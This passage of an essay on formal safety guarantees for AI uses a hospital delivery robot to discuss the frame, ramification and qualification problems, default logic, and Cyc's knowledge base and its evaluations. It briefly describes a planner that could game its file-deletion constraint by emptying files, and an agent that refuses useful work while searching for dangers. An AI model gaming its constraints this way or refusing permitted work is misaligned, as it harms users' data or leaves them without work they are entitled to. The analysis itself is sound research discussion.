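4. The robot can therefore drive straight out, which takes four seconds.

Every step follows from the axioms. But in this hospital a fire alarm closes both doors to hold back smoke, and it also cuts off the radio control. If the alarm goes off while the robot is in the lobby, the robot will be stuck in front of a fire exit during a fire. A rule checker like ONCOCIN's would find nothing wrong.

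Researchers have acknowledged this assumption. In their teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the limitations of the basic situation calculus. An exogenous action comes from outside the system, like the alarm. Schubert restricted his method to predictable worlds "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes", in which known agents cause everything of interest. He also had no general method for deciding which agents can affect which fluents.

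Once someone thinks of the alarm, the engineers can change the axiom to allow for it going off at any moment. Step 3 then fails, so they learn about the danger before any harm is done and can send the robot by another route. They could also allow for anyone opening or closing any door at any time, which is much closer to the truth, but the engine could then prove very little about doors. The engineers have to trade the strength of their proofs against the chance that the axioms are false. Sensors make this trade-off easier. If the robot checks door 9 just before it enters, it relies on the axiom for only a few seconds, although the alarm could still go off in that time.

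### Indirect effects

Even when engineers know every action, they may overlook some of the actions' consequences. If the robot pushes a trolley from the pharmacy to ward 3, everything on the trolley moves too, including a vial inside a box on a tray. Working out such indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

Suppose the engineers write that an object changes place only when the robot pushes that object. They also write that whatever is on a trolley is in the same place as the trolley, and that nothing is in two places at once. Each statement looks reasonable, but together they lead to a contradiction when the robot pushes the trolley carrying the vial from the pharmacy to ward 3. The first implies that the vial is still in the pharmacy, the second that it is in ward 3, and the third that it can't be in both. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the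 engine could then prove both that the robot is safe and that it isn't.

Schubert avoids this by writing the indirect causes into the axiom. An object leaves a place only if the robot walks away and the object is either the robot itself or something it is carrying. "Carrying" covers whatever the robot holds, whatever is in or on that, and so on. In his example, a robot picks up a blue box with a cup inside and walks off. From about twenty axioms, he proves that the cup has moved, the box is still blue, and a doormat elsewhere has stayed put. If there was also a video camera where the robot started, the axioms don't determine where it is afterwards, because nobody has stated whether it is attached to the robot.

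In a complicated machine, people may not be able to write out every chain of causes like this. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes a program called the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its control system failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the program derived the other effects from rules describing the system. Lifschitz notes that explanation closure doesn't extend easily to such indirect effects. The designers used a default rule that Reiter had proposed in 1980, before his successor state axioms. If a fact is true before an action, and assuming it is still true afterwards leads to no contradiction, the program concludes it is still true.

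After the Yale shooting problem, many researchers doubted that this rule could work. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott tested a different default, which minimized abnormality. He also describes writing effects as one-way rules, which allow reasoning from an action to its result but not back. With such rules, the engine can't infer from the person's survival that the gun was unloaded, so it no longer produces the unwanted story. The Shuttle was a demanding test, but a favourable one in one respect. People had designed its circuits and could describe how each part affected the others, whereas no such description exists for the patients and visitors in a hospital.

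### A planner with orders not to do damage

Descriptions of what actions change can also help to prevent harm, since a machine often does harm as a side effect of following an order. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine telling a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, they designed a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and gave it two types of constraint:

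- "Don't disturb" protects a condition throughout the plan. If the condition is true at the start, no action may make it false, even for a moment.
- "Restore" protects a condition only at the end. The agent may uncompress a file to search it, for example, but has to compress it again afterwards.

"Don't disturb" constraints take priority over the user's orders, so the agent refuses an order that it can't carry out without breaking one. The user's orders take priority over "restore".

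In the disk example, the user might add a "don't disturb" constraint that every file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. Before the planner adds "delete paper.tex" to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Here, deletion would break the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner can copy the file to tape first, or give up on deleting it and look for another way to free the space. Two other options don't apply in this case. The planner could ignore the effect if the file had already been missing at the start, or prevent the effect if deletion removed the file only under certain conditions. The comparison is quick, even when there are many constraints.

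"Don't disturb" constraints also never conflict with each other, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. By contrast, Weld and Etzioni note that no program can check in general whether a set of the usual constraints on behaviour is consistent. A "don't disturb" constraint doesn't require the agent to correct anything that was wrong before it started. With such a constraint on fire exits, the hospital robot would never block one, but it could drive past an exit that someone else had blocked.

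For their guarantee, Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have exactly the effects in their descriptions. They also ban general rules such as "whatever is on a trolley moves with it". This avoids the ramification problem, but the designers have to list every indirect effect of every action by hand.

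Someone also has to decide what counts as damage. The backup constraint protects a file's existence but not its contents, so an agent that could empty a file without deleting it might free the space by erasing the only copy of the data. That would be specification gaming, but the planner's proof of safety would still be valid.

Weld and Etzioni's title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They saw serious problems with the inaction clause, because an agent without complete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. They presented their planner as a call for more research, and thought the most important open question was how to do without assuming a static world and complete information.

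### How much of the problem is solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved", and Lifschitz agrees that Reiter's default has been vindicated. Shanahan requires a full solution to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and he judges several existing methods adequate for research in logic-based AI. He leaves open the wider philosophical problem of how a system could tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing.

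This verdict seems right about the logic. The frame problem is no longer a good reason to think that written rules can't describe a changing world. The solution also makes some mistakes easier to find. Few people would read 960 frame axioms carefully, but if a fire officer reads that door 9 closes only when the robot closes it, the officer can immediately object that the alarm closes it too.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, that whether an action leaves most things unchanged depends on which facts people choose to describe. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so turning off the refrigerator changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies that logic can represent this change concisely, but accepts that the choice of facts still needs a justification. The hospital's engineers can leave out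 fridgeons, but they might also leave out smoke, and then no proof would cover it.

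## Can the exceptions to a rule ever be listed?

A successor state axiom describes what an action changes if the action works. For example, a robot holds a box after picking it up, but only if the box is within reach, light enough to lift and not strapped to a shelf. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each requirement is easy to state, but the list soon gets too long to use, and anyone can still think of something to add.

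The hospital's engineers meet the same difficulty when they write a rule for deliveries:

BatteryCharged(s) AND LiftWorking(s) AND CorridorClear(s) → At(robot, ward 3, do(GoTo(ward 3), s))

This rule is false as it stands, because a bandage wound round the robot's axle would also stop it. The engineers can add NOT AxleJammed(s), which makes the rule more accurate but harder to use. The engine has to prove every condition before it can conclude that the robot will arrive, so it can't reach that conclusion if nobody has checked the axle. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes the same problem with birds. If the rule is that a bird flies if it isn't a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that Tweety flies.

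People don't normally reason like this. McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The person suggests walking to a bridge upstream, and after hearing that there is no bridge, suggests a helicopter. When he sees the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle doesn't rule out either possibility. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve the puzzle without being told so.

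### Assuming the usual case

McCarthy's remedy is circumscription, the method that the Yale shooting problem later embarrassed. Here the engine assumes that nothing prevents the boat from crossing except what follows from the known facts. Reiter's remedy is a default rule, which he built into a formal system in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). Cyc relies on default rules too. In Reiter's logic, the engineers could write:

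TriesToMove(s) : CanMove(s) / CanMove(s)

If the robot tries to move, and nothing known implies that it can't, the engine concludes that it can. The engine only has to show that the part of the rule after the colon is consistent with everything else known, not prove that it is true.

The engineers' original theorem about fire exits assumed that the robot can always move when it tries to. They now replace that assumption with the default and list the exceptions they can think of, which are a flat battery, a closed door, a person in the way and a jammed axle. The robot reaches door 7 just as a bed is coming towards it, and the engine reasons as follows:

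1. Nothing in the knowledge base implies that any of the four exceptions applies.
2. By default, the robot will therefore be able to move when it tries to.
3. It can wait beside the exit for five seconds while the bed passes, and leave well before its ten seconds are up.

But a bandage has just jammed the axle, and nobody has noticed. When a nurse reports it, the engine withdraws steps 2 and 3, but by then the robot is stuck in front of the fire exit. If the cause had been something the engineers hadn't listed, such as spilt glue, even the nurse's report might not have changed the conclusion, because no rule connects glue with moving.

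### Treating the records as complete

A related method, the closed-world assumption, treats any statement that the engine can't derive as false. Reiter's example is an airline schedule. If it shows no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, travellers conclude that there isn't one. The airline couldn't reasonably print every flight it doesn't offer, such as Toronto to Bombay. Most of what people know about any world is negative in this way, so the assumption saves a great deal of writing and computing. But Reiter warns that it presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. If a list of locked doors is incomplete, the engine will conclude that the missing doors are unlocked.

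Suppose the hospital has 200 rooms and isolates two of them, rooms 12 and 31, to stop an infection from spreading. The robot must stay out of isolated rooms. The engineers enter Isolated(12) and Isolated(31), and under the closed-world assumption the engine treats the other 198 rooms as not isolated. When the robot has a delivery for room 14, the engine looks for a proof of Isolated(14), finds none, concludes NOT Isolated(14) and lets the robot in. If a doctor isolates room 14 at 9:00 and nobody updates the list until 9:20, the robot could enter the room during those twenty minutes and spread the infection.

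The engineers could instead list the rooms that robots may enter. Robots would then stay out of any unlisted room, including those in a new wing that nobody has recorded yet. This wouldn't protect room 14, because its old entry would still give permission. McCarthy notes that the results of circumscription depend on which properties people choose to describe. Recording permissions is usually safer than recording prohibitions, because a forgotten entry then leads to a missed delivery rather than an infection.

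### Conclusions that a new fact can remove

A classical conclusion survives any new fact because, as McCarthy explains, its proof uses only its own premises. The default proof about door 7 also includes the step that nothing in the knowledge base implies a jammed axle. That step depends on the entire knowledge base, so any new entry could make it false and undo the conclusion.

That makes the proof harder to check. A fire officer who reads a classical proof can question each premise. The most important premise of the proof by default is that the knowledge base leaves out nothing relevant, and the officer can't check this by reading the knowledge base. McCarthy acknowledges that a conclusion from circumscription is correct only if people have taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside puzzles it is a conjecture. In the terms of Russell and colleagues' theorem, φ now includes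 the assumption that there are no exceptions apart from the recorded ones, so an unrecorded exception can void the guarantee even when the logic works as intended.

Withdrawing a conclusion is also easier than undoing its effects. Reiter describes a program that plans a customer's trip assuming she will start from Palo Alto, and is then told that she will start from Los Angeles. To correct the plan, the program needs a record of which conclusions depend on which defaults. Such a record is enough to fix an itinerary, but a robot that has already given one patient's insulin to another can't undo that by updating its records.

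Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the hospital wants to keep one of its two lifts free for emergencies. One default reserves lift 2 unless the engine can prove that lift 1 is reserved, and another reserves lift 1 unless the engine can prove that lift 2 is. The conclusion depends on which default the engine applies first. If two robots apply them in different orders, they take different lifts and leave none for emergencies. Reiter calls rule sets that behave like this unacceptable.

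He also points out that there may be no algorithm to determine whether a default applies. The engine has to establish that something does not follow from the knowledge base, and no program can always do this in first-order logic. A finite list of doors and positions avoids this problem, but not the others.

McCarthy argues that probabilities don't avoid the problem of unlisted exceptions, because people have to think of a possibility before they can give it a probability, and nobody solving the puzzle thinks of sea monsters. An estimate based on the four listed exceptions, such as a 99.9% chance that the robot can move, would leave out spilt glue. Engineers could instead count how often robots get stuck for any reason, which would include causes nobody had listed. That count would be useful evidence, but it would come from observing robots, not from the rules.

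### Finding the facts that matter

So far the failures have come from facts or rules that the knowledge base lacks. A system can also fail to use what it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagines three robots, each with a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb:

- R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come along as well.
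- R1D1 derives the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off.
- R2D1 separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it. He quotes Marvin Minsky's objection that axioms about relevance can't make a robot do this in classical logic. Adding axioms only allows more conclusions, so the robot would still derive all the useless statements, as well as new statements that they are useless. More accurate knowledge wouldn't be enough either. Dennett supposes that the robot R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to pick out that fact from irrelevant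 ones, such as a 0.999996 probability that there will be no live elephants in the room.

This is less of a problem for a safety proof than it first appears. R1 fails because it acts without proving that its plan is safe. If its specification said to keep the battery away from bombs, a planner could start from that requirement and work out where the bomb would end up, without considering the walls. Weld and Etzioni's planner similarly compares the effects of each action with a list of constraints. Engineers who want a proof before they switch a robot on can also let the engine run for days. But somebody still has to name each danger, because a specification about bombs wouldn't lead the planner to check whether the wagon will run over someone's foot.

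### Could anything be relevant?

Jerry Fodor thought relevance was a problem for any theory that treats the mind as a computer. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) contrasts perception with thinking. Perception uses a limited store of information, which is why two lines in a familiar illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. Thinking can draw on anything a person knows, and Fodor compares it to scientific discovery. A rail strike, for example, may seem irrelevant to an insulin delivery, but it might keep away the night nurse who would put the insulin in the fridge.

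Deise (2008), in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, reconstructs Fodor's argument and rejects it. With the claim about relevance made explicit, the argument is:

1. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other.
2. To reach a conclusion rationally, a thinker has to take account of all the relevant evidence it has.
3. People sometimes reach conclusions rationally.
4. No computational model can take account of all the relevant evidence in this way.
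5. Therefore, no computational model can capture how people think.

Premise 1 is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible, and the rail strike is one of many examples. The weak point is the combination of premises 2 and 3. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, describe someone who decides to cook osso bucco for Granny because she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant that specializes in the dish. The cook also knows that Granny once complained about the quality of veal but doesn't think of it, and the decision is still reasonable. Sperber and Wilson argue that people never consider all the relevant evidence, so by Fodor's standard nobody is rational and premise 3 is false. Deise argues that if the standard in premise 2 is relaxed enough to make premise 3 true, there is no longer a good reason to think a computer couldn't meet it.

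According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers go further and hold that even reasoning and planning are done by specialized systems. Their view would also undermine premise 3, but not premise 1, because a fact can matter to a decision even if nobody's mind is built to consider it.

Fodor replied that human limits don't explain where a thinker should stop looking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson suggest weighing the likely effect of a piece of information against the effort of processing it. On their account, people start with whatever they notice or remember most easily, and continue as long as it leads to useful conclusions. This also explains why nobody bothers with Fodor's "fridgeons", since nothing further follows from learning that a particle is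 one. Sperber and Wilson admit that the method would abandon some lines of thought with great hidden potential.

I find their answer convincing as an account of good reasoning, and today's language models are further evidence against premise 4, since they often pick out what matters in an everyday question. But premise 1 alone is a problem for a guarantee, because if any fact might be relevant, nobody can show that a list of exceptions for the open world is complete. A system that skips lines of thought that usually lead nowhere may also miss a rare danger that one of them would have revealed.

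### Closing the domain or stopping the robot

In some domains, people can make the list of exceptions complete by design. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. This notation has no way to represent a leaking boat, so a proof that a plan works needs no exception for one. The same is true of chess, because its rules determine everything that can affect a game.

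A hospital can't make its corridors as closed as a game, but it could build the robots a tunnel with locked doors and no fire exits. The walls would keep out beds, visitors and most loose bandages, and engineers could inspect them. This would make a guarantee possible, provided that the walls and locks hold and that the list of remaining exceptions, which might include floods and power cuts, is complete. However, the tunnel wouldn't reach the patients' beds. Closing a domain for legal and moral rules would be harder still, because their terms are often vague.

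Another approach is to let the robot act only when it has proved that every listed condition holds. McCarthy gives the example of a railway line that is unsafe to cross if a train may be coming. A cautious traveller waits if they can't rule out a train, even if they don't believe one is coming. If the hospital robot followed such a rule, it would have to test its axle before waiting at door 7, and it would wait somewhere else if the test was inconclusive.

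Having the robot refuse a trip whenever it can't confirm a condition can also restore a guarantee, but only if it has a safe way to refuse, and stopping in front of a fire exit isn't safe. Refusing also becomes less practical as the list of conditions grows. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance on any trip of being unable to confirm a given condition, independently of the others. It would refuse about 18% of its trips with 20 conditions and about 63% with 100.

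More seriously, the rule catches only doubts about listed conditions. If the battery, doors, corridor and axle all pass their tests, the robot will go ahead even if there is glue on the floor. It has no condition about glue, so it doesn't flag the case as unfamiliar. An extra rule to stop in any unusual situation would need a definition of "unusual", and that definition could have gaps too.

Defenders of defaults can point out that people rely on them too. Reiter thinks default reasoning may be the norm, since people usually have to act on incomplete knowledge. Dennett observes that people who carefully plan how to move a piano often overlook an obstacle they could have foreseen. They avoid worse trouble by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. The robot could make such checks too. If it rolled a few centimetres every second while it waited by door 7,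 it would soon discover a jammed axle and could call a porter to push it away.

This is a good defence of the robot's performance, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Hospitals employ porters without proof that they will never block a fire exit, because experience has shown that porters rarely do and usually notice when something is wrong. After enough trials, a hospital could reasonably accept a robot on the same grounds, but its confidence would rest on the trials rather than on a proof from the rules.

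## How complete did the largest commonsense knowledge bases become?

Once the hospital's engineers have heard about spilt glue, they can add a rule about it. If people kept adding such rules long enough, they might write down nearly everything that matters in ordinary life, and unlisted exceptions would become rare. Cyc, begun in 1984, is the largest attempt to do this by hand.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains that he didn't expect programs to pick up common sense by reading or by learning from data, because both seemed to require common sense already. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. Lenat's earlier program EURISKO had searched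 for discoveries on its own, but for Cyc he decided to write a million axioms by hand. He hoped that Cyc could then add to its knowledge by reading and learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He thought the plan had little chance of success, but saw no alternative.

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, Cyc had roughly a million hand-written axioms. These included that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Lenat believed that the program was close to being able to start learning, but people kept writing axioms by hand for decades. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the total at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years.

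### Why counting rules doesn't measure coverage

Cyc's staff found much of this knowledge by reading ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had taken for granted. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head belongs to the horse, because barns don't have heads. The staff would record this and then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". They would add that an animal has only one head and that two animals don't share one. These are default rules because they have exceptions, such as rare two-headed births.

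General rules save a lot of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living things form tens of millions of pairs, too many for Cyc's staff to write a separate rule for each, such as "no moose is a mouse". They instead entered the biologists' classification and added one rule, that two categories don't overlap unless one falls under the other. Lenat therefore called the exact number of assertions a "red herring". Millions of separate rules would have made Cyc look much larger without allowing it to derive anything more.

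Like the closed-world assumption, a general rule of this type can turn a missing fact into a false conclusion. If the hospital used such a rule for medicines and nobody had recorded that insulin is a refrigerated drug, the engine would conclude that it isn't, and the robot might leave the insulin in a warm corridor.

Many assertions are true only in some situations, so Cyc's staff assigned each one to one or more contexts, of which about 10,000 had names by 2023. Cyc can therefore answer that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. But a true assertion can lead to a false conclusion if the engine uses it in the wrong context. Lenat describes an everyday context in which everyone involved is presumed to be more or less healthy, sane, sighted and not a baby. Many people in a hospital don't fit that description, so engineers using Cyc there would have to validate the choice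 of context as well as the assertions.

### Over a thousand reasoners

Cyc's builders wanted to represent almost anything people say, including what one government hopes another believes. This required a very expressive language, so Levesque and Brachman's trade-off applies fully. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* that Lenat at first felt the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. Lenat and Marcus write that the team spent years looking for a fast general method and now think there probably isn't one.

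The team instead built many special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. There were 20 in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general program would have to work through a long chain of places, each inside the next, but this reasoner looks up the answer in a table computed in advance. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc gives each problem to the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on it, then repeats this with whatever remains until it has an answer or runs out of time.

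Cyc used to run a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote that the team switched it off about ten years earlier because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. He says the only effect was that Cyc ran slightly faster.

This decision was sensible for everyday questions, but it matters for a guarantee. Lenat had already acknowledged in 1995 that the team had given up logical completeness, so a conclusion may follow from Cyc's axioms without Cyc ever deriving it. If such an engine finds no argument that the hospital robot will block door 7, the robot may be safe, or the engine may lack a reasoner suited to the question. If the robot instead had to prove each trip safe before starting, incompleteness would only make it refuse some safe trips.

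Soundness is also harder to establish. Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc's reasoning as completely sound. A proof would have to cover all 1,100 reasoners, some of which store knowledge in their own formats. If the table of places contained a mistake, Cyc could reach a false conclusion from true axioms.

### Arguments a hundred steps long

Lenat and Marcus's main case for Cyc is that people can audit it. Cyc can list every step behind an answer and the source of every fact it used. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, most of them probably accidental, and asked Cyc to look for a chain of causes behind each one. One chain led from a mutation next to a certain gene, through a protein and a chemical reaction, to early osteoporosis about ten steps later. A biologist can dispute any step of such a chain.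 This one also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, so the researchers could test it against the clinic's records, which were evidence from outside the knowledge base.

Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc produces a "strong argument" rather than a guaranteed theorem. Most of the six axioms in their longer version of the smiling parent example are only usually true. They also warn that errors become more likely as an argument gets longer, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps.

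If each of n steps holds independently with probability p, all of them hold with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

The conclusion can be true even if a step fails. A parent who doesn't love the child might smile anyway, for example. So 37% is the chance that every step holds, and the chance that the conclusion is true may be higher. The steps also may not be independent. If they all fail in the same rare situation, such as a fire, the whole argument could be 99% reliable. If each fails in a different situation, the argument could in theory always fail, because a hundred separate 1% risks can add up to 100%.

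Cyc can't do this calculation for most of its arguments, because its assertions generally have no probabilities. Lenat removed them early on, objecting that people were making up figures such as 0.99982 and then adjusting the last digits so that one rule would rank just above another. Cyc's staff instead record that one assertion is less likely than another, and the engine compares the arguments for and against each answer. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rules that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home and that most people in Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc ranks the argument from the second rule higher because it is more specific.

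This is a reasonable way to choose between two answers, but it gives no estimate of how often the preferred answer will be wrong. A hospital would need that estimate before relying on a hundred-step argument about insulin.

### Accuracy is easier to check than coverage

Even a short argument needs the right premises to be in the knowledge base. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) separates coverage from accuracy, which is the share of assertions in the knowledge base that are true. Davis presumes that Cyc's accuracy is close to 100%, because people wrote the assertions by hand. This would be simple to check. A reader who found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen assertions could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the assertions were false. Davis adds that the builders may have used the same symbol in slightly different senses in different assertions. Each assertion could then be true in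 its own sense, and a reader who checked them one at a time wouldn't notice the inconsistency.

Calculating a knowledge base's coverage requires knowing how much relevant knowledge there is, and nobody can count the facts of common sense. Davis writes that there is no representative sample of commonsense inferences, and that he has no idea how to build one.

Cyc originally had a more definite goal. Its builders planned to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. This would at least have given outsiders something to check. Davis asks whether that was still a goal in 2016, how close Cyc was to it, and whether it was too vague to achieve.

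He proposes testing Cyc on several collections of problems, such as the inferences people make when they read a short story. When Cyc failed, the evaluators would find out why. The knowledge might be missing, the engine might be too weak or too slow to use it, or Cyc might have chosen a wrong answer over the right one. These failures need different repairs, and adding more rules would help only if the knowledge were missing.

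An evaluation like this would depend on help from Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, because outsiders find the system hard to use. OpenCyc, a free version from 2012, has about 239,000 concepts and 2 million facts, most of which only place things in categories. ResearchCyc, which researchers can license, has about 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. Davis cites a 2010 usability study by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who reported that ResearchCyc's hierarchy of contexts was 50 levels deep in places. Davis couldn't tell whether this was deliberate, unavoidable or careless.

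The size of Cyc also limits what an audit can achieve. At ten seconds per assertion, one person would need about seven working years to read 5 million assertions and about 42 to read 30 million. A team could do this in far less time than writing the assertions took. The readers could check accuracy, but they would learn little about what was missing, and they couldn't keep all the assertions in mind to see how they interact.

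Many researchers have used simpler resources instead. ConceptNet stores each fact as two concepts and a relation between them, such as "knife, used for, cutting". Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that this format expresses general knowledge awkwardly or not at all. Its entries are easy to read and check, but they can't express even the hospital's fire-exit rule.

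### An exam on 70 pages of chemistry

Coverage is easier to measure in a subject with a textbook. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding large tests of knowledge bases in the 1990s. Its High Performance Knowledge Bases programme (1996–2000) mainly tested whether teams could quickly build systems that had over 100,000 axioms, did something useful and didn't break down. A later programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tested systems on about ten pages of a biology textbook, but the questions didn't come from an established exam.

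Project Halo was more rigorous. In the early 2000s the company Vulcan paid three teams to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. SRI International led one team, which included Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, and Cycorp and Ontoprise fielded the other two. After four months, Vulcan locked the systems so that nobody could change them, then released an exam of 100 questions modelled on Advanced Placement chemistry, which American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a panel checked that the translations added and omitted nothing. Three chemistry professors then graded the systems' answers and explanations.

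Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, report the results:

| Team | Score for correct answers | Score for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues, who built SRI's system, estimate that 49% corresponds to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, enough for course credit at many good universities. This was an impressive result because Vulcan had deliberately made some questions too hard and the teams had little time. SRI's system scored 70% on the multiple-choice questions but only 35% on the hardest section, where students have to explain things in their own words.

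Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but the team could not show that the extra knowledge helped. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cyc, because its program gave more than one letter on some multiple-choice questions and got no marks for them. On the detailed questions, where this couldn't happen, it did slightly better than its rivals. Some of its explanations were over 16 pages long, and graders complained that trivial steps buried the important chemistry. Proofs like that are hard for people to audit, even if every line is readable.

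SRI's analysis of its mistakes is useful because the team could trace each one to a cause:

- Someone had entered a false axiom, that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (a broad class of acids). Any chemist would have known better, but the people typing in the rules weren't chemists.
- The builders had assumed that questions about ionic equations would always concern chemicals in solution. One question was about a chemical heated to 300°C.
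- The system couldn't explain the difference between the two 3s in 3HNO₃. It represented them as different things, but it had no method for describing how two of its concepts differ.
- Parts of the syllabus were missing, because encoding it was slow.

A chemist who read the false axiom could have corrected it at once, which supports the case for written knowledge. But SRI already had chemists on its team, who had summarized the textbook in 35 pages for the others to encode, and the error still got through. Barker and colleagues conclude that chemists should enter the knowledge themselves, with better tools.

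SRI's team spent about 28 person-months on the 70 pages, or more than a week of one person's time per page. The work cost each team roughly $10,000 per page, which is affordable for a short list of safety rules but probably not for everything that could happen in a hospital. Chemistry is also an easier subject than hospital life, because a textbook defines what the system has to cover.

### Two verdicts on Cyc

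Davis reports that most AI researchers, including many who work on knowledge representation, regard Cyc as an elaborate failure. Yuxi Liu reached the same verdict in *Cyc* (2025). Liu estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever developed general intelligence. Liu also thinks that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse.

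These totals work out to about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule, even if they include time spent on the inference engine, so writing a rule is cheap. It is harder to know which rules are missing and to get an engine to use the right ones, and spending more on writing rules would not have solved either problem.

Davis infers that Cyc's paying customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had funded it for 30 years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that was meant to find patients for clinical studies and show the reasoning behind each choice. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher who considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base in existence and whose group had used its representations for decades. This is all compatible with Liu's verdict, because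 a knowledge base can be useful for finding patients without covering common sense, especially if a doctor looks at the results.

Chaudhri and colleagues draw a different lesson from Cyc's history and call for a new collection of knowledge that people can inspect and verify. They argue that robot builders, for example, still have to write down knowledge about the world again for each project. Outsiders can't build on Cyc, because access to it is restricted and OpenCyc contains only a small fraction of it. The paper has over 30 authors and came out of a workshop with more than 50 researchers.

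They propose many separate modules, however, rather than a second Cyc. Each module would include a record of its sources and the situations it applies to, and engineers could install it as easily as software. Language models would draft much of the content and people would review it. This seems more realistic, because a module about hospital fire doors has a limited subject, and a fire officer could judge whether it was complete. But the modules would have to work together. A module about fire doors and another about infection control might each be complete, while neither covers a fire on an isolation ward.

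### Common sense without written rules

Lenat's original reason for writing Cyc by hand no longer holds. The Winograd schema challenge tests common sense by having programs work out what pronouns refer to. Chaudhri and colleagues note that programs now do well on it without the explicit common sense it was meant to test. Language models learned to do this from text, which Lenat had thought impossible without a large stock of hand-written knowledge.

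Their remaining weakness is consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries. By this stricter standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

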